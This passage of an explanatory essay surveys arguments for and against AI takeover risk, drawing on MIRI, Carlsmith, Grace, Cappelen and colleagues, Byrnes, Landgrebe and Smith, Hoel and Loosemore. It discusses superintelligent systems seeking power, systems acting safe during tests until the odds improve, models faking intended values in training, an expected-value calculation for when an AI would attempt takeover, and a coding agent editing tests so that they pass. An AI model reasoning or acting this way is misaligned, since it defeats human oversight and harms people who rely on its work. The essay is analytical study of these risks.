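MIRI argues for the third premise by claiming that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. It adds, correctly, that our ignorance of the details doesn't make good outcomes as likely as bad ones. But counting possible goals has the same problem as the power-seeking theorems, because developers don't choose goals at random. MIRI's argument therefore also depends on its claim that present methods will very probably produce the wrong goals, which Carlsmith thought was uncertain.

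MIRI is confident about the fourth and fifth premises because of how strong it expects the system to be. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, while a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also expects that AI systems able to improve themselves would get better at doing so. It points to Go, where programs went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the strongest.

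Chess programs improved slowly, and could beat club players some thirty years before one beat the world champion in 1997. If general ability improved as slowly, people would have years to use human-level systems for safety research and defence. Carlsmith puts less emphasis than some writers on a sudden jump in ability, which helps explain why he is less sure about the fifth premise. But slow progress would only let people test systems still too weak to take over, and a system waiting for better odds would pass those tests.

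Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book, explains why a superintelligence would want control and not just influence. Whatever its goal, it would prefer plans that are more likely to work. A plan that takes a week leaves less time for accidents than one that takes a century, and if a plan leaves no important decisions to others, nobody's refusal can make it fail.

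Shulman's point about modest odds applies here too, since a takeover that might fail is itself an unreliable plan. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on the superintelligence being so far ahead of humans that an attempt would carry little risk. If they are right about that, the fifth premise is close to certain for any system that wants power.

### Weak goals and small errors

In a list of counterarguments written for AI Impacts in August 2022, Katja Grace challenges the earlier steps. She mainly disputes that an advanced system would be "goal-directed" in the dangerous sense, meaning that it would always take the action that best serves a single goal. Such a system has a reason to control almost everything. If one system aimed to make all things red and another aimed to make all things cubes, they could settle on red cubes, but they would still fight if there wasn't enough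 energy for both projects.

A system can reliably produce a result without behaving like that. Grace imagines a housekeeping machine built from a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It keeps the house tidy, but it never looks for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in its design pushes it to become more consistent. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents.

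Omohundro expected machines to remove their own inconsistencies, but Grace points out that such repairs can fail. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

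Grace also doubts that customers would want the most single-minded systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. In the world she describes, an AI working for Walmart plans and forecasts much as a good manager would. It doesn't invent technology to manipulate everyone's brain, because managers don't behave that way.

MIRI replies that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* similarly predicts that novel scientific projects that would take many people several years will require robust goal-directed behaviour. This is a good answer to the example of the housekeeping machine, because nobody can write fixed responses to laboratory results that nobody has seen yet. But human scientists also complete projects that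 take years, and hardly any of them seize resources by force to do it, so persisting at a task doesn't require taking every opportunity that would help.

Scientists have other values that hold them back, and Grace's other main objection also concerns values. People's values differ, so an AI whose values were slightly different from what its designers intended might still fall within the human range. A future it shaped might be no worse than one shaped by a stranger.

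Yudkowsky has argued that small omissions from a machine's values would be disastrous. If somebody leaves out boredom, the machine's ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that leaving the nose out of a face would also be disastrous, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never do it. A system that learned human values from many examples probably wouldn't miss boredom, as a person listing them from memory might.

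Grace makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the intended values, since its real values could be almost anything. The comparison with faces has another weakness. An image generator is built to produce typical faces, while a powerful planner searches for whatever scores highest by its own standard, and can find options that the standard wrongly scores highly. The coffee robot did this when it switched to whichever trick its designers had missed. Small errors are less dangerous in a system that doesn't search very hard, so Grace's second objection is stronger if her first is right.

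The two objections also affect different parts of Carlsmith's argument. Weak goals would make power-seeking less likely. Nearly human values might only make the results of a takeover tolerable. People would still lose control, but there would be reason to doubt the sixth premise.

### Ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead bases its calculation on the ways humanity could survive. It starts with a two-premise argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. It then identifies four ways in which one of these premises could be false. Humanity is destroyed only if none of the four occurs.

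They consider the next few thousand years and define survival broadly. Their definition includes a world in which AI systems govern but leave people free to run their private lives, so some takeovers would count as survival.

In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, and scaling up language models may never enable them to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems may help researchers past such obstacles. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be dangerous enough, so the inability claim would have to cover them too.

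In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Every country and company would want the others to stop first, and the ban would have to hold for thousands of years. A frightening accident might produce the necessary agreement, as the Hindenburg disaster ended airship travel. Safety technology that prevents a medium-sized disaster could therefore also prevent a ban that would have stopped a larger one. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents to win support for a ban, but say they don't support causing any. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that unrest over lost jobs might work better. Cappelen and colleagues answered that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and that angry workers in one country have little influence over policy in another.

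The third route is *alignment*, which here requires surprisingly little. An AI could be aligned without loving or even serving people, for example if it were interested only in obscure mathematics or left for space. But nobody would pay for such a machine, and if one left, the companies would keep working until they had one that stayed and did something useful. Useful machines will serve some people against others, compete for scarce resources, and have reasons to resist human control.

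Rory Svarc objected that conflict needn't end in destruction, since rival states mostly coexist despite their conflicting goals. Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point, but note that states restrain one another partly because they can retaliate. People might not be able to retaliate against a superintelligence.

In the last of the four, *oversight*, people detect dangerous systems and switch them off, however capable the systems become. Cappelen and colleagues think small risks would add up. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. But the chance of disaster over fifty years would be only about 5 percent. Their case against oversight is therefore much weaker for anyone mainly concerned with this century, unless the annual risk rises as the systems improve, as Cappelen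 and colleagues expect.

Leonard Dung proposed another route, and they accepted it. Several superintelligences might exist at once, with the aligned ones holding back the rest. Suppose each has a 40 percent chance of being aligned. With only one, humanity has a 40 percent chance of having it on its side. With a large number, about 40 percent would be on humanity's side, and if all of them bargained peacefully, the aligned ones could secure roughly that share of the world's resources. But the superintelligences might fight instead, and making one safe might also make it weaker than its rivals.

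If each of the original four routes has a 50 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. The chance of destruction rises to about 66 percent if each route has a 10 percent chance of working, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90 percent chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90 percent estimate unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent.

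Dung pointed out that their method overstates the danger if it leaves out some ways of surviving, and they agreed in principle. Carlsmith's method understates the danger, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his six premises are false.

### Would decency learned from human text last?

Language models complicate the third premise, because they first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Most people are not ruthless, and a system that imitates them might not be either. In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, that this source of decency will not carry over to superintelligence. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

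Byrnes points out that an AI choosing actions at random would never build a successful company or found a new science. He thinks there are only two ways, in practice, that an AI could find the right actions. It may imitate skilled humans, as he thinks today's language models mostly do, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. Reinforcement learning usually produces systems of the second kind.

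Byrnes expects a consequentialist system to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. If its objective is to make a person happy, it might forcibly drug them. If its designers punish lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Evolution gave people social instincts that counteract such ruthlessness, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do the same for a machine.

Byrnes accepts that present language models are not ruthless, but argues that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. Humans invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. For science to advance there, something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection has to depend on which ideas achieve results, and that over the centuries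 it would dilute whatever the models had learned from human text. He concludes that either language models never become superintelligent and another kind of AI does, or developers turn them into consequentialists.

One commenter objected that developers already use a growing share of reinforcement learning, which should make Byrnes less sure that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The commenter's more important objection was that a system might become consequentialist and still keep the human-like goals it started with. The commenter noted that people in the sealed world would make progress without becoming ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough, perhaps with extensive notes, might do the same.

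Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he is after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But he said it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month in a way that would transfer to a completely new subject. The commenter thought that language models with more reinforcement learning and better memory probably could populate the sealed world, but that developers would probably make them ruthless by accident.

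Byrnes's argument is strongest when results alone determine which traits a system keeps. But developers can keep rewarding honesty and restraint alongside success, and Carlsmith thought this kind of selection might achieve a good deal. The difficulty is that they can only reward honesty they can check. A program can confirm that code passes its tests far more easily than it can confirm that the model meant well, so heavier training on such rewards could still make the model less decent in ways nobody was measuring. Whether this happens is partly an experimental question that Byrnes's sealed world can't settle.

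### Recent estimates

Estimates of the chance of extinction published in 2025 and 2026 still differed widely. MIRI, whose leadership puts the chance above 90 percent, reposted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong in August 2025. Byrnes belongs to the same camp, and in February 2026 he called a 50 percent chance of surviving continued AI development "deliriously over-optimistic". He also described a larger, less pessimistic group, which he loosely associated with the effective altruism movement and employees of the AI company Anthropic, and put their estimates between 5 and 50 percent. In January 2026, Cappelen and colleagues gave a minimum of 5 percent, which would put them near the bottom of that range if it were also their best guess.

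The doubters are harder to place on this scale. The 2026 review found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, an assessment of the evidence that doesn't convert into a percentage. Individual experts can also give inconsistent estimates. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes a statement he made in April 2024, which put the existential threat at more than 50 percent.

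These estimates rest on different assumptions and cover different periods and outcomes. MIRI's figure assumes that governments don't respond aggressively, and Byrnes's assumes that AI development continues. Cappelen and colleagues cover thousands of years and include outcomes short of extinction. Carlsmith's original 5 percent covers only the years to 2070 and allows for the possibility that nobody can build APS systems by then or has much reason to. Granting his first two premises raises it to about 10 percent. Most of the remaining gap between his estimate and MIRI's 90 percent comes from disagreement about whether developers can make these systems safe and whether people could stop unsafe ones.

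## Landgrebe and Smith on why a formal machine could not rule an open world

Carlsmith gave a 65 percent probability to his first premise, that by 2070 people could build AI capable of seeking power. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think no machine will ever match human intelligence. If they are right, nobody needs to ask whether a superintelligence would hesitate. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) is the most ambitious defence of the inability claim, because they call such a machine mathematically impossible and not merely difficult to build.

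Landgrebe and Smith define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Their argument about AGI has five steps.

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
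3. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms only put mathematical models to work.
4. So no computer will ever equal human intelligence.
5. Ruling the world would take at least human intelligence, so machines will never do it.

### What makes a system complex

The second step uses "complex" in a special sense. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A jet engine has thousands of parts, but it is complicated, not complex. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it works normally and becomes a complex system when it gets out of control.

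In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features that make a system complex in this sense. The human body has all of them. Its parts and boundaries change over time. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, whereas in Newton's physics only mass and velocity matter. All four fundamental forces act in it. Food supplies it with energy, so it never settles into equilibrium. What counts as part of the body and what counts as its surroundings keeps shifting. It can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later, and it is non-ergodic.

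A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, a thousand rolls of a die by one person average about 3.5, and so do single rolls by a thousand people. As an example of a non-ergodic process, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The two multipliers average 1.05, so the average across all possible players grows by 5 percent a round. But a win followed by a loss turns one player's $100 into 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds a few enormous winners bring the average to about $13,000, while the typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about 52 cents.

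The gamble shows how an average over many cases can mislead someone who has to live through one of them. It doesn't show that computers can't handle non-ergodic processes, since a few lines of arithmetic describe this one completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Unlike the gamble's rules, the patterns in those systems keep changing.

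Changing patterns are a problem for machine learning. Training usually looks for a model *f* with a low average error on *n* examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for missing it. A low average error on these examples predicts later error only if later cases come from the same distribution. A program that learned to price houses during a boom might do well on every test and still misprice them in a crash. Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its surroundings are always changing, so past data can never guarantee future performance.

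But a model without a guarantee can still perform well. Someone who learned to drive in Buffalo has no guarantee of driving well in Rome, but most such drivers manage. To rule out a capable machine, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that its performance must fall below the human level when conditions change, and their mathematics shows only that it might.

### A machine without a will

In an interview with Thomson (2023), *Where this is no will there is no way*, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a machine will never have anything like a human will, because it runs algorithms, and algorithms cannot want anything. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, add that nobody can model will or consciousness mathematically, which is the same reason they give against machine intelligence. They conclude that an AI cannot be evil or will a takeover.

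Simon had suggested that some machine might outperform people at gaining power even if it coped imperfectly. Landgrebe and Smith answered that only a being with a will can seek power, and that chimpanzees have a will but computers don't.

This answer doesn't deal with Omohundro's argument, which doesn't require a machine to have a will in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. Even if we don't call the coffee robot's calculation wanting, its owner still can't turn it off. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about the will, they have ruled out malice, but Omohundro and MIRI don't assume malice. They would need a further argument that a machine without a will can't carry out long plans.

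### Dreyfus and the sense of what is relevant

Half a century earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers then mostly wrote explicit rules for their programs to follow. Dreyfus argued that formal rules can't capture the human sense of what is relevant in a situation, which people acquire through having a body, a childhood and a culture.

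Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difficulty with pauses in conversation. The right length for a pause depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone. A programmer could write a rule for each of these, but the program would then need more rules to recognise a memorial dinner, and others for a memorial dinner at which the guests have started telling jokes. Each rule requires a judgement about when it applies, and writing down that judgement produces another rule.

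Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, replied that Dreyfus had described the limits only of logical, rule-based systems that don't learn. A neural network adjusts itself to examples instead of following hand-written rules, and may pick up regularities that no programmer could state. Landgrebe and Smith extend the criticism to these systems. A trained network is still a mathematical model of past data, so they expect it to fail in situations that its data didn't cover. Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based programs of his day, but Landgrebe and Smith's criticism has to hold for every learning method anyone might invent.

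### Does a machine have to model the brain?

AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world without a model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such programs play better than people, but deny that the programs are intelligent. Following the philosopher Max Scheler, they call behavior intelligent only if it is a suitable response to a new situation, made suddenly and without trial and error. By this definition, a machine that designed a weapon by testing a million variants in simulation would not have behaved intelligently, but it would still have the weapon.

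Simon points out that emulating a system can mean copying a particular system or building one that behaves like others of its kind. Forecasters can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, but not one that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, the complexity of the brain may make it impossible to copy a particular person into software, as some people hope to do in order to live forever. But an AI developer only needs a new system with human-level intelligence, and it isn't obvious that such a system must be as complex as a human.

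There is good evidence that brains are hard to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Scientists have mapped all of its connections and still can't model its behaviour. But the worm is evidence only about building AI by copying brains, which is not how companies are building today's systems.

One objection from physics is that copying the brain is possible in principle. David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and everything the brain exchanges with its environment. They argue that nobody will ever be able to supply this information, but they don't deny that a computer could run the simulation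 with it.

This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than mathematical impossibility. William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, and don't rule out other kinds of theory. Smith told the University at Buffalo, for *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, which he doesn't expect. But a barrier that new mathematics could remove is different from one that exists for what the book calls "a priori reasons of mathematics".

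Landgrebe and Smith also answer the objection from physics by arguing that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. That is true, but real brains don't predict it either. A perfect simulation of a skilled diplomat would be as good at diplomacy as the diplomat, despite being equally uncertain about the future.

The fifth step is even weaker, because Carlsmith's APS systems need to excel only at some tasks that bring power. A machine could therefore be dangerous even if it were very bad at dealing with small children.

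### How accurate a model has to be

Landgrebe and Smith require a model that is "adequate" and "synoptic", which Simon explains as accurate enough for the task at hand. Rapaport misread them as requiring a perfect model. They replied that science can't model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that solves a new problem on its first attempt.

How accurate an emulation needs to be depends on the task. Landgrebe and Smith compare a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. But a partial emulation can be enough to get people off the coast before a storm. Simon adds that physicists can't exactly solve the equations for three or more bodies in most cases, yet NASA has succeeded with missions such as DART, which deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid. He suggests that someone determined to find a good enough approximation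 often can.

He turns this into a dilemma about whether people cope with events like hurricanes and stock market crashes. If they do, they manage it with rough and often mistaken models, so rough models are enough. If they don't, a machine doesn't have to cope with such events to equal them. Landgrebe and Smith agree that an argument resting on adequate models of the environment would have this flaw, but say they never made that argument. They say that the brain responds suitably to unpredictable events without any preparation and without working like a computer. This answer avoids the dilemma, but it also means that a system can cope with an open world without a good mathematical model of it, so the world's unpredictability is not by itself a reason why a machine couldn't.

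Astral Codex Ten draws a less comforting conclusion from the same premises. Engineers often build things they don't fully understand. If complexity prevents anyone from predicting how an intelligent system will behave, perhaps people can build such systems but can never prove them safe.

### Would the argument have ruled out fluent language?

The book appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as Janna Hastings notes in *In Our Own Image* (2024). It has a chapter on why machines will not master human language, and according to Astral Codex Ten it treats that mastery as necessary and sufficient for AGI. Since then, language models have become a large test of the second step, because human language is clearly a product of complex systems.

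Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keep the core argument and the chapter. They apply the argument to language models and describe AI systems as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. They also add a discussion of practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, rather than knowing facts about it. They think no training data could capture this knowledge, because much of it is unconscious.

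In a 2024 exchange with their critics, Landgrebe and Smith denied that ChatGPT had changed anything. They called it narrow AI with a very large repertoire, able to respond only to prompts that relate to its training material. It computes a likely continuation of the text it receives, which in their view is not taking part in a conversation. They support this by arguing that after a few turns, a conversation could have taken more courses than there are stars in the galaxy, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a model for all of them.

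Language models write new sentences that are grammatical and make sense, though the same counting argument would imply that they can't. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Models can still learn to write sensible sentences because most strings are nonsense and the rest share patterns. For the argument to work for conversations, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that conversations share too few patterns to be learned.

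Landgrebe and Smith did not predict that machines would fail to produce grammatical text, and they already discussed models that could in the first edition. They now count language models, which get syntax mostly right, as partial models of a complex system. But the five steps of their argument don't establish how good a partial model can become. Someone who accepted the argument in 2022 could have expected either clumsy chatbots or today's fluent ones. The argument therefore can't show whether a partial model could ever be good enough at persuasion or planning to threaten people.

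They respond by questioning the evidence that language models are generally capable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which leading models scored around 80 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a test designed to avoid this problem, leading models scored only about 23 percent when it came out in 2025.

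Landgrebe and Smith treat this evidence fairly, noting that the newer test is also harder, which explains some of the difference, and that a flawed test doesn't prove the ability is missing. But they also predict that machines won't be able to handle sequences that are absent from their training material. A score of 23 percent on unfamiliar problems already counts against the strict version of this prediction. More recent results in mathematics and research test it further.

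### Limits on prediction

Some sceptics don't try to prove that superintelligence is impossible, but ask how much its intelligence would help if it existed. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that it would be little better than people at some tasks. Some of these are too easy, such as tic-tac-toe, where a competent human can't be beaten. Others, including many predictions about chaotic systems, are so hard that even this mind would do badly.

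In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. If errors doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring it a million times more precisely would add about twenty. Eventually quantum uncertainty prevents any further improvement.

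Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable as well. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though scientists don't know how much this affects the brain as a whole. If it does, an AI might find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. A superintelligence could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, as climate scientists do, and Heninger and Johnson expect that it could do much better than humans at other tasks.

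Readers of the essay replied that controlling a system doesn't always require predicting it. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they build roofs to keep out the rain. An expert pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it within reach of the flippers. An AI could likewise observe how people reacted and adjust its plan.

This is a good reply as long as the AI stays in contact with what it wants to control. One commenter observed that an AI that had to keep correcting its influence over someone could lose that influence if the person went on a nature retreat. A government that noticed manipulation could also cut the connection, and because of chaos, the AI's earlier nudges would then no longer lead to any particular outcome.

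### Trade-offs and games nobody can win

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives two further reasons for doubt in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He first argues that intelligence involves trade-offs, because getting better at some things makes others harder. Evolution produced many species adapted to different niches, but none that is best at everything. Hoel expects AI to develop the same way, with separate systems for filtering spam, landing planes and doing taxes.

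Any system with a fixed budget faces trade-offs, but MIRI noted that AI companies can add computing power. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, which could hardly have happened if each gain had required an equal loss. A general system can also use specialised ones. A language model that plays chess badly can run a chess program and copy its moves.

Hoel then supposes that a machine is a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on. He would still not worry about it. If it had to play chess with only its king and pawns, an ordinary player with a full set could beat it. He thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently at the video game StarCraft if it had to start 30 seconds late. As games become more complicated, predictions get worse, and numbers and resources matter more. Hoel compares taking over the world to a StarCraft game in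 which the machine starts with a single drone and humanity's bases already cover the map.

Hoel is right that intelligence can't make up for every disadvantage, but his conclusion depends on the machine starting with almost nothing. One of his readers thought people were more likely to give AI control themselves, by letting it make more and more of their decisions. An AI that already ran a company's servers, payments and correspondence would have much more to start with than one drone. Another reader agreed that there was little to fear, but because the machine would choose not to try, rather than because it would be unable to succeed. Finding a safe niche is much easier than conquering the world, so a machine concerned about its survival would have little reason to take the risk.

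### Many skills at once

According to a related argument, AI development leads to a takeover only if it produces an AI that both wants power and is able to win it. The second condition looks very hard to meet. About eight billion people already have general intelligence, and none of them can conquer the planet. To do so, an agent would presumably need to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, computer security, engineering and running large organisations.

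If these five skills were independent, only one person in ten billion would be in the top 1 percent for all five. Specialisation makes the combination rarer still. The winner of an Olympic triathlon would lose to a relay team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner.

The calculation is less persuasive for AI, because an AI's skills often improve together. Developers also have commercial reasons to aim for this combination of skills, since a system that could run a multinational company would need most of them. A team of specialist AIs could also attempt a takeover, though they would all have to pursue the same goal, and people might be able to replace the one coordinating them.

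A more general reply, which also applies to Heninger, Johnson and Hoel, is that a contender needs only an advantage over rivals who face the same limits, not near-perfect ability. No poker player can predict the next card, but over thousands of hands the better players win money.

The problem with this reply is that an AI might get only one attempt at a takeover. A better poker player comes out ahead over thousands of hands, but a weaker player often wins a single one. With only one attempt, unpredictability would lower the AI's chance of success and give it a reason to wait. The system in the first section's example attempted a takeover at a 50 percent chance of success but not at 40, so if chaos kept the chance at 40 percent, it would behave well for as long as nothing else changed.

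The system's rivals would also include other AIs, some of them perhaps working for people. This competition makes an advantage harder to gain, but it may also make the system less willing to wait. Suppose it expects a stronger AI to replace it next year, so carrying on is now worth 0 instead of 30, while success is still worth 100 and failure −20. An attempt is then worthwhile at any chance above one in six, since 100 × 1/6 − 20 × 5/6 = 0. At 20 percent odds, the system would try, and it would fail four times out of five. People would probably learn a great deal from such failures, as long as the damage was limited.

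### Ruling without intelligence

Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, accepts nearly everything in Landgrebe and Smith's book. He agrees that computers will never acquire general intelligence, because nobody can fully model complex systems such as the brain. But he still thinks computers may rule the world, so he suggests changing the book's title and removing its subtitle (*Artificial Intelligence without Fear*) and last page.

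Fjelland questions whether ruling takes general intelligence, and cites the politicians of the past decade as a reason for doubt. He worries about what he calls the degeneration effect, in which people who rely on a technology lose the skills it replaces and stop noticing its mistakes. He doesn't expect a robot uprising. When the autopilot disengaged on a flight from Newark to Buffalo as the plane was losing lift, the captain pulled the controls back instead of pushing them forward, and everyone on board died. Fjelland expects similar losses in reading and writing, as search engines and chatbots take over work that teaches people to think.

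Worries that technology will weaken people's abilities are older than computers. Astral Codex Ten quotes Winston Churchill complaining in 1925 that newspapers did "an immense amount of thinking" for ordinary people. Landgrebe and Smith concede that drivers are losing the ability to read maps, but reply that their book is about whether people can create intelligence, not what technology does to its users. That limit is reasonable for a book about intelligence, but it is harder to defend when they also promise that machines will never rule the world.

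Fjelland describes a loss of control without a takeover. One of his examples is the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston in 1995. An hour into the voyage its satellite navigation antenna failed, but the system kept reporting positions, and the crew relied on them for thirty hours until the ship ran onto a sandbar. The navigation system determined where the ship went, though it had neither a will nor general intelligence. The crew could have regained control at any moment by checking their position another way, but a society that had relied on AI for decades to plan its food supply might no longer have anyone who knew how to plan it without AI.

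## The Maverick Nanny and whether understanding human values brings restraint

A machine with the skill to run an open world might still hold back from seizing it if it understood people well enough. Loosemore (2014) defends a bold version of this idea in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He starts from a scenario that Gary Marcus described in the New Yorker, in which an all-powerful computer told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore calls this machine the Maverick Nanny and thinks the story contradicts itself. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed such a plan, so he finds it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

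Bill Hibbard had made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling people, becomes enormously powerful, and fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore says his objection is about logic and doesn't assume that the machine shares our morals. Any such machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be off, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. When the programmers tell it that the drip plan is exactly the sort of error a design fault would produce, the story works only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. It would then be treating its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions are fallible.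 Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

Loosemore blames the doctrine on a picture of AI in which the machine reasons with explicit statements and maximizes a single utility function. He prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Context therefore matters, and no single line of code determines the machine's goals. He points out that nobody has built a human-level mind of the logical kind, while about seven billion people already have minds of the swarm kind. Some of those people have been tyrants, so this is less reassuring than he suggests.

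He also predicts that a logical machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm. In the 2014 paper, he says this would make the machine safe, but in an essay version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would probably be safer.

### Knowing what people meant

Whether the drip is a mistake depends on the standard the machine uses. Suppose engineers build the nanny's goal around a brain-scan reading that they believe measures happiness. Because the machine accounts for its own fallibility, it checks whether the drip really produces the highest readings, finds that it does, and goes ahead. The programmers protest, truthfully, that they meant something else, but their intentions have no bearing on the readings.

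Rob Bensinger, who has written about AI safety for MIRI, answers more generally that a machine may know what people meant and not care. A machine smart enough to be dangerous is presumably smart enough to work out how to make itself safe, but it will do so only if its makers have already given it a reason to. They can't leave the whole job to the machine, because they could trust it with the job only if they had already made it safe. Bensinger thinks this problem is urgent if people are likely to build a decent artificial programmer before they can build an excellent artificial ethicist.

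Yudkowsky considered adding code to check the machine's plans against its programmers' intentions. He worried that if this code made the machine maximize the programmers' satisfaction, it might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would do the rewiring before it checked. Loosemore is right if the machine must check before every action, because rewiring somebody's brain is an action. But if the programmers' satisfaction is just another quantity to maximize, Yudkowsky is right, because forced approval would increase it as much as approval freely given.

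Understanding does improve a machine's behaviour when the machine uses it to interpret its instructions. A language model comes closer to this than the nanny does, because it interprets instructions in ordinary sentences with the same grasp of language that it uses for everything else. If someone asks for help making their grandmother happy on her birthday, it suggests a phone call or a visit, not drugs. Some people therefore object to Bensinger's argument on the grounds that today's models both understand such requests and carry them out as intended. That behaviour is good evidence against the idea that machines will take every instruction literally.

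Understanding human values may not restrain a model that has something to gain from reading its instructions loosely. *AIs as Modern Genies*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a coding agent that is told to make software pass its tests and might edit the tests instead. An agent clearing a backlog of insurance claims might deny them all. The article proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what the person meant. A model that edits the tests could probably explain why no customer would want that, so teaching it more about customers might not help.

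### Sotala's attempt to reconcile the two sides

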